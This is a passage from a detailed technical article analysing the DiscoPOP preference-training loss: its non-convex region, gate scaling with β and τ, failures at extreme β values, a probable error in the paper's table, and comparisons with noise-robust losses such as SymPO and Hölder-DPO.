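The DiscoPOP paper explains the non-convex region in one sentence, calling it potentially helpful for "introducing a curriculum or for stochasticity". Lu and colleagues tested neither idea, but they did examine another hypothesis, that the region catches pairs with unreliable labels. Sakana AI's announcement lists the non-convexity as an interesting feature without explaining it.

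A curriculum presents training examples in a helpful order, usually from easy to hard. DiscoPOP could have a similar effect if pairs that are easy to learn got past the hump first and received large gradients there, while harder pairs stayed in the dip until changes in the model moved them out. The published run log contains a related rationale that GPT-4 generated for another loss. The logistic term was meant to dominate early in training and a hinge term later, with the margin as a stand-in for the stage of training.

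This explanation has two problems. A curriculum normally postpones the hard examples, whereas DiscoPOP trains the model in the wrong direction on pairs that haven't left the uphill stretch. Training also makes only two passes over the data, which leaves little time for an ordering to develop. Testing the idea would require tracking the margins of individual pairs during training to see whether the pairs that cross late are the harder ones.

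"Stochasticity" presumably means that the reversed pushes act like noise, which can help an optimizer leave a poor solution. But the curve isn't random, since it always gives the same slope for the same ρ. At the first update, every pair gets the same reversed push, so there isn't even any variety between pairs. Later, the effect would depend on which pairs were in the region. In the film-review snapshot, 1.35% of the pairs were there, or fewer than two in a batch of 128. The effect could still matter early in training, when the share was much higher, but the pushes are mostly alike at that stage, which makes them a poor source of noise.

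### Theory that rules the shape out

Theories of preference training generally exclude losses like DiscoPOP by assumption. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies why DPO and similar methods often make the chosen response less likely while the margin grows. Its analysis covers any differentiable convex loss that decreases around the initial margin, "as expected from a reasonable preference learning loss". DiscoPOP is not convex and does not decrease around the initial margin.

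The DPO run described above shows the effect they studied. On average, the held-out chosen responses lost about 72 nats of log-probability and the rejected ones about 107. DPO starts by making both responses less likely, and since DiscoPOP's first update runs in reverse, it should start by making both more likely, with the rejected one gaining more. Once most pairs are past the hump, the usual behaviour should return, but the theory doesn't describe the transition.

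*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a more permissive framework that also excludes DiscoPOP. It replaces convexity with quasi-convexity, which for a single curve means that it may fall and then rise but can't fall again. DPO, IPO and the convex losses of Tang and colleagues all qualify, as does the Savage loss, which only falls. DiscoPOP doesn't qualify because it falls, rises and falls again. The paper calls it "nonsensical" to include losses with several modes, and gives no further argument.

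DiscoPOP recovers the majority's preference even though its loss slopes upward at zero. A convex loss needs a negative slope at zero to do this, but a non-convex loss can do it without one. If a share p of raters prefers the first of two responses, the expected loss is p · f(x) + (1 − p) · f(−x). For DiscoPOP, the minimum is on the majority's side whenever p differs from one half (calculated for this reference). The upward slope doesn't change which side has the minimum, because it affects only small margins and the loss is lower at larger ones.

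When raters are evenly split, DPO's expected loss is lowest at a margin of zero. DiscoPOP's is lowest at a βρ of either 0.48 or −0.48 (a ρ of 9.6 or −9.6), so its optimum favors one response even though the raters favor neither. With complete freedom to fit the preferences, the best solution would still rank every pair as the majority does, so the difficulty at the start concerns the path that gradient descent takes.

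### Another loss with the same hump

The published run log contains something close to an ablation. One of GPT-4's proposals, the annealed logistic-hinge loss, uses the same gate as DiscoPOP but blends the logistic loss with the hinge loss:

f(βρ) = (1 − σ(ρ)) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(ρ) · max(0, 1 − βρ).

At ρ = 0, the hinge and exponential losses both have a value of 1 and a slope of −1. The annealed loss therefore starts with the same value (0.847) and slope (+0.78) as DiscoPOP, and the two curves stay close together throughout the region where they rise. The annealed loss has a local minimum of 0.785 at ρ = −2.37 and a local maximum of 0.876 at ρ = 1.35 (calculated from the code).

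This loss scored 7.669 on MT-Bench, where DPO scored 7.888 and DiscoPOP 7.916. It fell 35 points short of DPO in total across the 160 grades. In its next message, GPT-4 suggested that the transition from logistic to hinge had been too aggressive. A steep transition also creates the hump.

The search produced a natural partner for this loss as well. The Adaptive Quantile Loss (AQL) blends the same two components in the same order, logistic on the left and hinge on the right, but its gate depends on βρ instead of ρ and is therefore 20 times gentler. AQL has no hump, and it scored 7.953. The table compares the slopes of the four losses at a β of 0.05, as calculated for this reference. (AQL's gate also has a small offset that depends on the batch. It is always close to 0.5 nats, the value used here.)

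| ρ | DPO | DiscoPOP | Annealed logistic-hinge | AQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.56 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.65 |
| −2.37 | −0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.66 |
| 0 | −0.50 | +0.78 | +0.78 | −0.67 |
| 1.44 | −0.48 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| 5 | −0.44 | −0.75 | −0.97 | −0.71 |
| 10 | −0.38 | −0.61 | −1.00 | −0.76 |
| 25 | −0.22 | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.888 | 7.916 | 7.669 | 7.953 |

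The comparison between the annealed loss and DPO alone can't show that the hump is harmful, because the two losses also differ on the right. The annealed loss's gradient stays near full strength from a ρ of about 5 to the hinge's corner at 20, then drops almost to zero. DPO's gradient fades gradually and never reaches zero. The average held-out margin in the DPO run ended at 35, so many pairs would have passed the point where the annealed loss goes flat. The plain hinge loss has the same corner and scored 7.881, which suggests that going flat at 20 doesn't ruin performance by itself, but the plain hinge loss also has a larger gradient on the left.

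The comparison with AQL is fairer because both losses are made of the same parts. The gap is 0.28, more than three times the difference between the two DPO models. This suggests that the steep gate hurts performance, at least when combined with a hinge. But the gentler gate also changes the slopes at 10 and 25, and Lu and colleagues list AQL because it was among the best of about 100 losses, so its score probably includes some luck. Each result also comes from a single training run.

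DiscoPOP has nearly the same dip and hump as the annealed loss but scored 0.25 higher, so the hump alone can't explain the annealed loss's poor result. DiscoPOP's good result doesn't show that the hump helps, either. Isolating the hump's effect would require a run with only the hump smoothed away, and that run is missing.

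## How β and the gate's steepness set the shape

DiscoPOP's loss rises around zero because its gate switches very quickly. The gate is this fast because GPT-4's code applies the sigmoid directly to ρ, but multiplies ρ by β before computing the logistic and exponential losses. With β at 0.05, the gate's input is therefore 20 times as large as the input to the two losses it blends.

GPT-4's instructions didn't rule out using ρ without multiplying it by β, and one of the four example losses, the squared loss, also does this. The inconsistency matters only when β changes, because the two losses then stretch or shrink while the gate stays fixed. Lu and colleagues found it in five of their seven selected losses and warned that it could keep models from converging.

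The corrected DiscoPOP loss uses the gate σ(βρ/τ) with τ = 0.05, which equals GPT-4's original gate, σ(ρ), at the β used in the search. Because the corrected loss depends only on βρ, changing β rescales the curve horizontally but leaves the heights of the dip and the hump unchanged.

Other published versions of the gate differ. In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, Lu and colleagues gave it as σ(ρ/τ), without β. At a β of 0.05, this gate is 20 times steeper than the one in the code. It would put the dip at ρ = −0.28 and the hump at 0.24, with an uphill slope at zero of about 30 instead of 0.78 (calculated for this reference). They also divided by τ in AQL's gate, which GPT-4 had already scaled by β, making that gate 20 times too steep as well. The final version corrects both formulas. Sakana AI's model card still gives GPT-4's original code, which has no τ. Training with that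 code at a β of 0.1 gives a slope at zero of only 0.02, so the hump almost disappears.

### How steep the gate has to be

The slope at zero is (1 − ln 2)/(4τ) − 3/4, as derived in the previous section. It is zero when

τ = (1 − ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.102.

With a larger τ, the gate switches more slowly and the loss falls at the starting point, as DPO's does. At τ = 1, the slope there is −0.67. DiscoPOP uses τ = 0.05, which is about half the threshold.

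The uphill stretch lasts slightly past the threshold, because the steepest climb is a little to the left of zero. It disappears at a τ of about 0.110. A slight bend in the wrong direction remains near zero until τ reaches about 0.42, but the loss falls all the way through it. (These values are also calculated for this reference.)

A τ of 1 is what GPT-4 would have produced by giving the gate the same input as the two losses. In that case σ(βρ) · exp(−βρ) equals σ(−βρ), and the whole formula simplifies to

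f(βρ) = σ(−βρ) · [1 + log(1 + exp(−βρ))].

This curve has no dip or hump. For βρ between −2 and 2, its slope is 1.11 to 1.37 times DPO's. With AdamW, this loss would be hard to tell apart from DPO in practice.

### A design or a slip?

The hump seems to have been an accident. In its code comment, GPT-4 wrote only that the mixture should depend on ρ. The published log covers a different run, so it doesn't include GPT-4's reasoning for DiscoPOP, but it does include the reasoning for the annealed logistic-hinge loss, which uses the same gate. There GPT-4 wanted to "switch gradually" from one component to the other, with a weight that "changes linearly through the logits" (where "logits" means ρ). But on the scale of βρ, σ(ρ) is close to a sudden jump. Lu and colleagues introduce the non-convex region with the word "surprisingly", so they had not planned it either.

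GPT-4 often confused the scale of ρ with that of βρ. Its first proposal in the log was a logistic loss with a safety margin, which subtracted 0.1 from ρ before multiplying by β. That shifts βρ by only 0.005 and changes each pair's weight by less than 0.5%, so the loss is almost identical to DPO. It scored 7.709 on MT-Bench, 0.18 below DPO.

That result also shows that the score is weak evidence of whether the hump was worth keeping. DiscoPOP's lead over DPO was 0.03, about a sixth of the gap between DPO and its near-copy, so the search could easily have kept an accidental feature that was harmless or even slightly harmful.

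If the shape of DiscoPOP's curve does give it an advantage over DPO, that advantage must come from the accidental inconsistency in scaling, since the consistently scaled version is nearly the same as DPO.

### What happened at other values of β

Lu and colleagues tested nine values of β, from 0.01 to 5, on the film-review task, and say they used the corrected formulas for these tests. The table shows the values of ρ, calculated for this reference, at which the dip and the hump would occur with the corrected gate and with GPT-4's original one.

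| β | Dip and hump, gate σ(βρ/0.05) | Dip and hump, gate σ(ρ) | Film-review run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 and 7.2 | −4.1 and 3.4 | stuck on negative reviews |
| 0.025 | −4.7 and 2.9 | −3.2 and 2.3 | converged |
| 0.05 | −2.4 and 1.4 | −2.4 and 1.4 | converged |
| 0.1 | −1.2 and 0.7 | −1.2 and 0.1 | converged |
| 1 | −0.12 and 0.07 | none | converged |
| 2.5 | −0.05 and 0.03 | none | collapsed |
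| 5 | −0.02 and 0.01 | none | collapsed |

The runs at 0.25 and 0.5 also converged. Lu and colleagues suggest that DiscoPOP struggles at the extremes because the search only used a β of 0.05. That can't be the whole explanation, since the loss worked at half and at 20 times that value. The two failures also look quite different, so they probably have different causes.

### Stuck at 0.01

The position of the dip supports the researchers' idea that training at β = 0.01 got trapped in it. At that β, a pair at the bottom of the dip has a ρ of −11.9, so the probability ratio between the two responses has shifted towards the rejected one by a factor of about 140,000. At β = 0.05 the factor is only 11. A model trapped at 0.01 would therefore be far more negative than one trapped at 0.05, which fits the mostly negative reviews.

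A small β also weakens the updates, whatever the shape of the curve. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at four values of β between 0.0005 and 0.01, with plain minibatch gradient descent. The initial gradients were proportional to β, and at very small values the model barely moved from the reference. The final KL divergence was highest at a β of 0.002 (0.83 per token) and lower at 0.01 (0.54), although people usually expect a smaller β to let the model move further.

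But weak updates are a poor explanation for the film-review failure, because they would leave the model near its starting point, and this model learned to write negative reviews. In Kruzhilov's experiments, training stalled only when β was below about 0.0012, and AdamW, which Lu and colleagues used, partly hides the effect. This comparison is only rough, since the stalling point depends on the model and the learning rate. A DPO run with a β of 0.01 would be a better check, but the published reward curves, including those for DPO, cover only values from 0.025 to 1.

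### Collapse at 2.5 and above

At β = 2.5 and β = 5, the loss spiked, then read 0, and the model's outputs became NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). Lu and colleagues suggest that a large gradient in the non-convex region may be the cause and that gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update, might help.

The calculated slopes don't support this explanation. With the corrected gate, the steepest uphill slope is 0.82 with respect to βρ at every β. With respect to ρ it is β times as large, or about 2.05 at a β of 2.5. But on the far left, the slopes of both DPO and DiscoPOP approach −2.5 at that β, so the non-convex region doesn't contain the largest gradients. The region is also less than 0.08 nats wide, so few pairs would be in it after the first updates. The gate in the paper's first version doesn't support the explanation either, because it produces no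 hump at these values of β.

Numerical overflow is another possible cause, though this is an untested inference made for this reference. The usual number formats for training, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16, can't represent exp(x) once x exceeds about 88.7, and store infinity instead. For a pair with a very negative βρ, the exponential term becomes infinite while the gate that multiplies it rounds to zero. Their true product is close to zero, but the computer evaluates zero times infinity as NaN, and one such pair is enough to corrupt the whole update.

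The overflow happens at a ρ of −1,774 when β is 0.05, −89 when β is 1, −35 when β is 2.5 and −18 when β is 5. This fits the pattern of failures. The loss would also spike before the overflow, since a pair close to overflowing already has a logistic loss of almost 89.

Overflow doesn't explain why the margins fell so far. Training may already have been unstable. At β values of 0.5 and 1, models trained with either DPO or DiscoPOP moved further from the reference model and received lower rewards, although a higher β should keep a model closer to the reference. DPO's loss has no hump, so at least DPO's deterioration must have another cause.

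The reported loss of 0 may come from the logging. Lu and colleagues adapted their training code from a Hugging Face project, and Hugging Face's trainer leaves NaN values out of the logged loss by default. If every step in a logging interval gives NaN, the log can show 0. The trainer also clips gradients by default. If the film-review runs kept that setting, they were already using the suggested remedy, and clipping can't repair a NaN anyway.

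GPT-4's original gate would explain the failures more simply. When ρ is very negative, σ(ρ) · exp(−βρ) is roughly exp((1 − β)ρ). As ρ falls, this shrinks toward zero if β is below 1 but grows exponentially if β is above 1. At a β of 2.5, one pair with a ρ of −10 would add more than 3 million to the loss. This change in behavior at a β of 1 fits the observed failures just as well. But this gate could have caused them only if the film-review runs used it, which would contradict the researchers' account. Rerunning the film-review task at a β of 2.5 with each gate, and logging the lowest ρ in each batch, would show which explanation is right.

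The overflow is easy to prevent, whether or not it caused the original collapse. Computing the gated exponential as exp(log σ(βρ/τ) − βρ) combines the two factors before either can overflow or round to zero.

### The loss in current libraries

Hugging Face's trainer sets DiscoPOP's τ through `discopop_tau`, which defaults to 0.05. The default β is 0.1, twice the value used in the search. With the corrected gate, this β puts the dip at −1.2 and the hump at 0.7. The documentation describes τ as controlling the shape of the loss but does not give the gate's formula, so users who change β need to check the source code to confirm that the gate scales with it. The DiscoPOP paper uses a τ of 0.05 to reproduce the scale of the search and does not compare it with other values, although the documentation describes it as the paper's recommendation.

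The DPO code from the chip company Cerebras is based on Hugging Face's but doesn't support DiscoPOP. It offers only the logistic, hinge and squared losses and `dpop`, which is a different method despite the similar name. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains how to replace the loss function and add new settings, which makes it possible to use other gates or the overflow-safe formula.

Raising τ from 0.05 to 0.12 is an easy way to closely approximate the missing ablation. The loss then falls everywhere, with a slope of −0.11 at zero, while most of the curve stays nearly the same. The slope changes from −0.61 to −0.59 at a βρ of 0.5, and from −0.62 to −0.55 at −0.5. Training several models at each τ, with β at 0.05 and different random seeds, would show whether the hump makes a difference larger than the noise.

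## Whether the non-convex region filters noisy labels

Raters make mistakes, so any large preference dataset contains some wrong labels. Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip in DiscoPOP's curve "could catch noisy or incorrect data points". This is the only explanation of the non-convex region that they checked against data.

They don't describe the mechanism, but the curve suggests one. A pair that settles at the bottom of the dip, where the slope is zero, no longer influences training. Updates on similar pairs would carry an ordinary pair past the hump, while a pair that the rest of the data contradicts would stay in the dip.

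### The film-review evidence

In the film-review task, GPT-2 learns to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. Training uses only the label on each pair, but the dataset also contains a score for each continuation. The score is a sentiment classifier's log-probability that the text is positive minus its log-probability that it is negative. Lu and colleagues computed ρ for every training pair and looked at the reward gap, the absolute difference between the pair's two scores.

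The 1.35% of pairs between the dip and the hump had an average gap of 0.981, compared with 3.9 for all other pairs. Lu and colleagues conclude that labels in this region are probably harder to get right, and that this helps validate their hypothesis.

A small gap makes a label less reliable. If raters followed the Bradley–Terry model with these scores as rewards, they would pick the lower-scoring review 27% of the time at a gap of 0.981 and 2% of the time at a gap of 3.9 (calculated for this reference). However, the comparison combines all pairs outside the region, which include two very different groups.

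### An error in the published table

The table behind these figures also gives separate averages for the pairs left of the dip and right of the hump, but they can't be correct as printed. The last row below shows the overall average recomputed from the three groups, and the last column shows the results with two of the means swapped.

| Pairs | Share of training set | Mean gap as printed | Mean gap after the swap |
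|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the dip | 6.22% | 4.086 | 1.141 |
| Between dip and hump | 1.35% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Right of the hump | 92.43% | 1.141 | 4.086 |
| All pairs, recomputed | 100% | 1.322 | 3.861 |

Only the swapped version reproduces the paper's reported overall mean of 3.861. It also reproduces the reported mean of 3.9 for all pairs outside the region, whereas the printed rows would give 1.33.

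The confidence intervals support the same conclusion. The interval is ±0.043 around the overall mean and ±0.045 around 4.086, and the second is almost exactly the width expected from 92% of the data. With only 6% of the data and the same spread, it would be about ±0.17.

Swapping the two shares instead of the two means would also fix the arithmetic. But then 92% of the training pairs would lie to the left of the dip, which would mean the model had learned to favour the rejected reviews. The DiscoPOP run at a β of 0.05 earned high rewards for positive reviews, so the means are much more likely to be the misplaced entries. The latest version of the paper, from November 2024, still contains the error.

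The table also repeats the earlier mislabelling of ρ as βρ. This probably affects only the labels, but if the researchers had applied the limits to βρ itself, the band would have been 20 times as wide and the 1.35% would describe a different set of pairs.

With the means in the right place, the average gap is 0.981 inside the region and 1.141 for pairs to its left, so the region no longer stands out. The paper gives a p-value of 4.29% for this difference, just under the usual 5% threshold. A test that allows for unequal spreads gives about 5.6%, calculated from the printed intervals. The large difference is between pairs to the right of the region and all the others.

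If a small gap marks a doubtful label, the dip misses most of the doubtful pairs. There are 4.6 times as many pairs to the left of the dip as in the non-convex region, and DiscoPOP trains on most of them almost as strongly as DPO does.

### Close pairs and wrong labels

A label can be unreliable because someone clicked the wrong button, or because the two responses are about equally good. Im and Li (2025) define the two cases separately in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* In a mislabelled dataset, every label flips with the same probability ε, no matter how obvious it is which response is better. In an uncertain dataset, the chance of a wrong label depends on the reward gap and is highest when the gap is small.

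Lu and colleagues defined the reward gap as the absolute difference between two reviews' scores, so a pair with scores of 5 and 1 has a gap of 4 whether the label favours the better review or the worse one. They had both scores, so they could have gathered direct evidence of wrong labels by counting how often the chosen review scored lower than the rejected one in each part of the curve.

Close pairs may also end up near zero whatever the loss. For two very similar responses, the two gradients that make up the gradient of ρ nearly cancel, so ρ barely changes under any loss. Similar reviews also tend to get similar scores. A model trained with DPO might therefore show the same small gaps, but Lu and colleagues did not make that comparison.

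A clearly wrong label should put a pair outside the non-convex region, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of ρ. Suppose the model has learned from other data to prefer positive reviews, and a pair would have a ρ of 30 with the correct label. With the wrong label, its ρ is −30, far to the left of the region. A mislabeled pair can land in the region only if its ρ would have been close to zero with the correct label.

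The non-convex region is more likely to filter noisy labels if the model starts to memorise individual labels. The strong push to the right on the wrongly labelled pair at −30 could bring it to the dip over several passes through the data, where the uphill stretch would stop it from reaching a positive margin. The dip would then usefully limit how far the model can learn a wrong label. But pairs caught in this way should have gaps typical of the whole dataset, around 4, and the average gap in the region is below 1.

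The pairs to the left of the dip have an average gap of 1.141, so they don't look like clear errors either. The film-review data probably contain few obvious mistakes, so they are a poor test of whether the non-convex region filters noisy labels.

Most pairs in the region also still contribute a gradient, because the slope is zero only at the bottom of the dip and the top of the hump. Between those points the loss rises by 0.092 over a βρ distance of 0.191, an average slope of 0.48 (calculated for this reference). This is about as steep as DPO's slope at the start of training, but it pushes the model in the opposite direction, against the label. For an evenly matched pair, this may do no harm on average. But at a gap of 0.981, the label is right 73% of the time by the Bradley–Terry calculation above, so reversing it does more harm than good.

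### Losses derived from label noise

Statisticians have designed non-convex losses specifically for wrong labels. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) brought one such family to preference training in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. Their method, SymPO, requires the loss ℓ to satisfy

ℓ(x) + ℓ(−x) = K

for some constant K and every scaled margin x. The benefit follows in one line. If a share ε of the labels is flipped, the expected loss on a pair is

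(1 − ε)·ℓ(x) + ε·ℓ(−x) = (1 − 2ε)·ℓ(x) + ε·K.

The noise shrinks the loss by a constant factor and adds a constant, and neither change moves the minimum as long as ε is below one half. Nishimori and colleagues prove more generally that if one reward function has a lower expected loss than another on clean data, it also has a lower expected loss on noisy data.

The logistic loss lacks this property. Since log(1 + exp(x)) equals log(1 + exp(−x)) + x, label flips turn DPO's expected loss into the clean loss plus εx. The extra term favors smaller margins, more strongly as the noise rate ε rises. For a pair whose clean label is always the same, the best margin falls from infinity to 2.2 at 10% noise and 0.4 at 40%. It stays positive, so DPO would still rank the pair correctly with unlimited data and a fully flexible model. Symmetric losses have the advantage when the model must compromise between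 pairs.

A convex loss can satisfy the symmetric condition only if it is a straight line, because the condition makes ℓ(x) equal to K − ℓ(−x), which is concave whenever ℓ is convex. Any symmetric loss that levels off must therefore be non-convex. Two examples that never turn upwards are the sigmoid loss σ(−x), which falls smoothly from 1 to 0, and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line between x = −1 and x = 1 and is flat elsewhere.

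The proof also covers raters who err more often in one direction, for instance because they favour a particular model's answers. Swapping the two responses reverses the label, so shuffling their positions at random doesn't change the loss. After shuffling, errors are equally likely in both directions. For example, if the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and raters label all of those correctly but get half of the others wrong, this is equivalent to flipping 10% of all labels.

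Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. With no added noise, the model trained with the logistic loss ranked 89.8% of the test pairs correctly, and the one trained with the ramp loss ranked 92.2% correctly. After the researchers flipped 40% of the training labels, accuracy fell to 58.3% with the logistic loss and 70.8% with the ramp loss. It was 68.8% with the sigmoid loss.

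The gains were smaller for language models. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and had GPT-4o-mini compare the Llama model's answers with reference answers. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Dataset and share of flipped labels | DPO | Ramp loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, none | 84.5 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
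| Anthropic HH, 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, none | 60.3 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5 | 59.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss led even before any labels were flipped, possibly because the original labels already contain errors or because the loss's shape helps for some other reason. On UltraFeedback its lead grew from 3.0 to 5.2 points as noise increased, which fits the theory. The ten random seeds behind each figure varied only the generated answers, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the models were retrained.

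### When a pair's influence fades to zero

A second approach, from robust statistics, uses the influence function, which measures how quickly the trained parameters change when a small share of flipped pairs is mixed into clean data. A loss is "redescending" if a flipped pair's influence falls to zero as its margin becomes very negative. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) adapted this property to preference training in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. They prove that DPO, IPO and three DPO variants designed for noisy data all lack it. The variants limit or reduce a flipped pair's influence but don't bring it to zero.

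Their own method, Hölder-DPO, has the property. It starts from the fact that DPO minimises a KL divergence between the data and the model's preference probabilities, and it replaces this with a divergence that is less sensitive to outliers. In the proof, this multiplies each flipped pair's DPO gradient by σ(x)^γ, where γ is a positive constant. The factor goes to zero on the far left, so a pair that the model considers very implausible barely affects the result. The loss used in training is

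γ·σ(x)^(1+γ) − (1 + γ)·σ(x)^γ, averaged over the pairs.

The slope of Hölder-DPO's training loss is −γ(1 + γ)·σ(x)^γ·σ(−x)². At γ = 2, the value used in the main experiments, this becomes −6·σ(x)²·σ(−x)², which is the same at x and −x, so the loss is also symmetric at that setting (calculated for this reference). The slope of the sigmoid loss also goes to zero on the far left, so the two lines of theory lead to similar curves.

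The next table compares the weights a pair gets at different margins, again calculated for this reference. A negative weight means training pushes the margin down.

| βρ | DPO | DiscoPOP | Sigmoid loss | Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.78 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The losses built for noise give undecided pairs the most weight and ignore pairs far to the left. DiscoPOP pushes undecided pairs backwards and keeps its full pull on the left. It is neither symmetric nor redescending. (PADLL, another loss from the 2024 search, halves the weight of every pair with a negative ρ, which is a crude step in the direction that the theory recommends.)

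Fujisawa and colleagues also tested their method, Hölder-DPO, on film reviews. They generated pairs with GPT-2 Large, removed those with nearly equal sentiment scores, and deliberately flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels in a training set of 10,000 pairs. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than the other methods at each noise level. They also used a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of the labels flipped. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of comparisons and DPO won 58.0%. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.7% and 60.2%.

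Hölder-DPO can also identify suspicious labels. After training, it estimates the share of wrong labels, sorts the pairs by σ(βρ), and marks the lowest-scoring pairs, up to that share. In the film-review test with 40% flipped labels, the method estimated a share of only 24%, but 93% of the pairs it marked were wrong. Setting γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41% and lowered the precision to 83%.

The marked pairs have the most negative margins. This matches the argument from the reversed sign of ρ that clear errors collect on the far left, where DiscoPOP treats them just as DPO does.

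Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the labels in the original Anthropic HH dataset are noisy, even with no labels deliberately flipped. In many of the pairs they inspected, both responses give information that a model should refuse to provide, so the labels look more like close judgments than mistakes. Removing the pairs marked as noisy improved every method they tried, and DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

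Neither theory handles close pairs well. Nishimori and colleagues assume that the error rate doesn't depend on how similar the responses are, which they name as a limitation. The error-detection method assumes that an accurate model would give flipped pairs a probability close to zero, which is false for near-ties. So the theories don't rule out some other treatment of the pairs that Lu and colleagues found in the region, but they give no reason to prefer DiscoPOP's.

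### How DiscoPOP would handle a flipped label

DiscoPOP favours correct labels over wrong ones when margins are small. It gives a correctly labelled pair at a βρ of 0.3 a weight of 0.73 and a mislabelled pair at −0.3 a weight of 0.55, whereas DPO gives them 0.43 and 0.57. DiscoPOP's advantage comes partly from the steep slope to the right of the hump, and it lasts until the margins reach ±0.48 (a ρ of about ±9.6). Beyond that point the mislabelled pair gets the larger weight, and at ±2 the imbalance is nearly as large as under DPO.

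This could make DiscoPOP slightly more tolerant of noise than DPO if many pairs stayed within 10 nats of zero. In the DPO run described earlier, the average held-out margin was 35 nats, so the effect would probably be small. The effect also applies only after the correctly labelled pairs have reached positive margins.

Early training is the harder phase for DiscoPOP. Im and Li study models after a limited number of updates, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. They show that the error on new pairs stays near zero, even at noise rates close to one half, if the two kinds of examples are well separated and there is enough data. Their guarantee covers DPO, IPO and the hinge loss. For losses other than the hinge loss, it requires f′(0) to be negative, which excludes DiscoPOP.

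The reason for the requirement is that flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies the average gradient of the first update by roughly 1 − 2ε. At any noise rate below one half, random flips therefore weaken the first step without reversing it, whereas DiscoPOP's positive slope does reverse it.

A direct test would be to flip a known share of the labels in the film-review data and record where the flipped pairs end up under DiscoPOP, DPO and the hump-free variant of DiscoPOP with τ at 0.12. If the filter works, flipped pairs should be over-represented in the dip, and the original DiscoPOP should lose less quality than the variant. The test would take less compute on the simulated control tasks that Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2025) built for *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*.

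### A pair on which raters are evenly split

A loss is called classification-calibrated if minimising it always recovers the majority's choice. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the first of two responses, and x is the scaled margin in its favour. The expected value of a calibrated loss is lowest at a positive x when p is above one half, and at a negative x when p is below it. If there is no finite minimum, the same must hold for any sequence of margins whose expected loss approaches the lowest possible value. DPO's logistic loss, the sigmoid loss and the ramp loss are calibrated, and so is DiscoPOP's loss, as calculated earlier.

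Nishimori and colleagues prove that the minimiser of a calibrated loss ranks all responses in the same order as the true reward. They also prove that a model with this ranking has a higher expected reward than the reference model. The proof assumes that every possible pair has some chance of appearing in the data and that training finds the exact minimum. Under these assumptions, DiscoPOP has the same guarantee as DPO.

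The guarantee still holds when labels are flipped at random at any rate below one half. With 30% of the labels flipped, a 70% majority shrinks to 58%, which is still a majority. Calibration therefore can't explain why DiscoPOP would handle noise better than DPO. Calibration also doesn't constrain the case where p is exactly one half, where the two losses behave very differently.

For an evenly split pair, DPO's best margin is zero and DiscoPOP's is 0.48 or −0.48, as noted earlier. Under DPO the model keeps whatever lean the reference model had, which is reasonable when the labels contain no information. One can find DiscoPOP's two optima by hand. On the positive side the gate is almost fully open, so the loss is exp(−x) for one label and log(1 + exp(x)) for the other. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

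exp(−x) = σ(x), so exp(x) = (1 + √5)/2 and x ≈ 0.48.

The expected loss is 0.790 at both optima, compared with 0.847 at zero. The table gives the same comparison for other splits, using values calculated for this reference.

| Raters who prefer the first response | Best βρ under DPO | Best βρ under DiscoPOP | Best βρ under the sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.48 or 0.48 | all equally good |
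| 55% | 0.20 | 0.63 | as high as possible |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.33 | as high as possible |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.29 | as high as possible |

DiscoPOP and DPO nearly agree when raters clearly prefer one response, and differ most when raters are closely split. When raters split evenly, DiscoPOP reaches a margin that DPO would reach only if 62% of them preferred the same response. At a β of 0.05, this margin corresponds to a ρ of 9.6, which changes the probability ratio between the two responses by a factor of about 15,000. Since the data give no reason to favour either response, small accidents early in training would decide which one the model favours.

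The sigmoid loss comes closest to giving evenly split pairs no influence. Because it is symmetric, the expected loss on such a pair is constant, so the opposing labels cancel at every margin. But with even a slim majority, the expected loss is minimized only by an unlimited margin, so a symmetric loss can recover which response people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

A pair with evenly split labels can't settle in DiscoPOP's dip either. When the copy with one label is at ρ = −2.37, where its slope is zero, the copy with the opposite label is at +2.37, beyond the hump. The second copy's gradient drives the two responses further apart, towards a difference of 9.6 nats.

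Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so this calculation applies to groups of similar pairs that the model can't tell apart and that raters labelled inconsistently. An isolated pair could still settle in the dip, and the model would then slightly prefer the response labelled worse, whether or not the label was correct.

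## Patterns shared by the other discovered losses

A feature of DiscoPOP is more convincing as a design principle if it recurs in other losses from the same search. Compared with DPO, both DiscoPOP and PADLL (Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss) give more weight, relative to misordered pairs, to pairs that the model already orders correctly (those whose ρ has turned positive). This suggests weighting pairs this way as a candidate principle, but the search also selected PFL (Policy Focused Loss), which does the opposite.

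### PADLL

PADLL is the DPO loss multiplied by a factor that depends on the sign of ρ:

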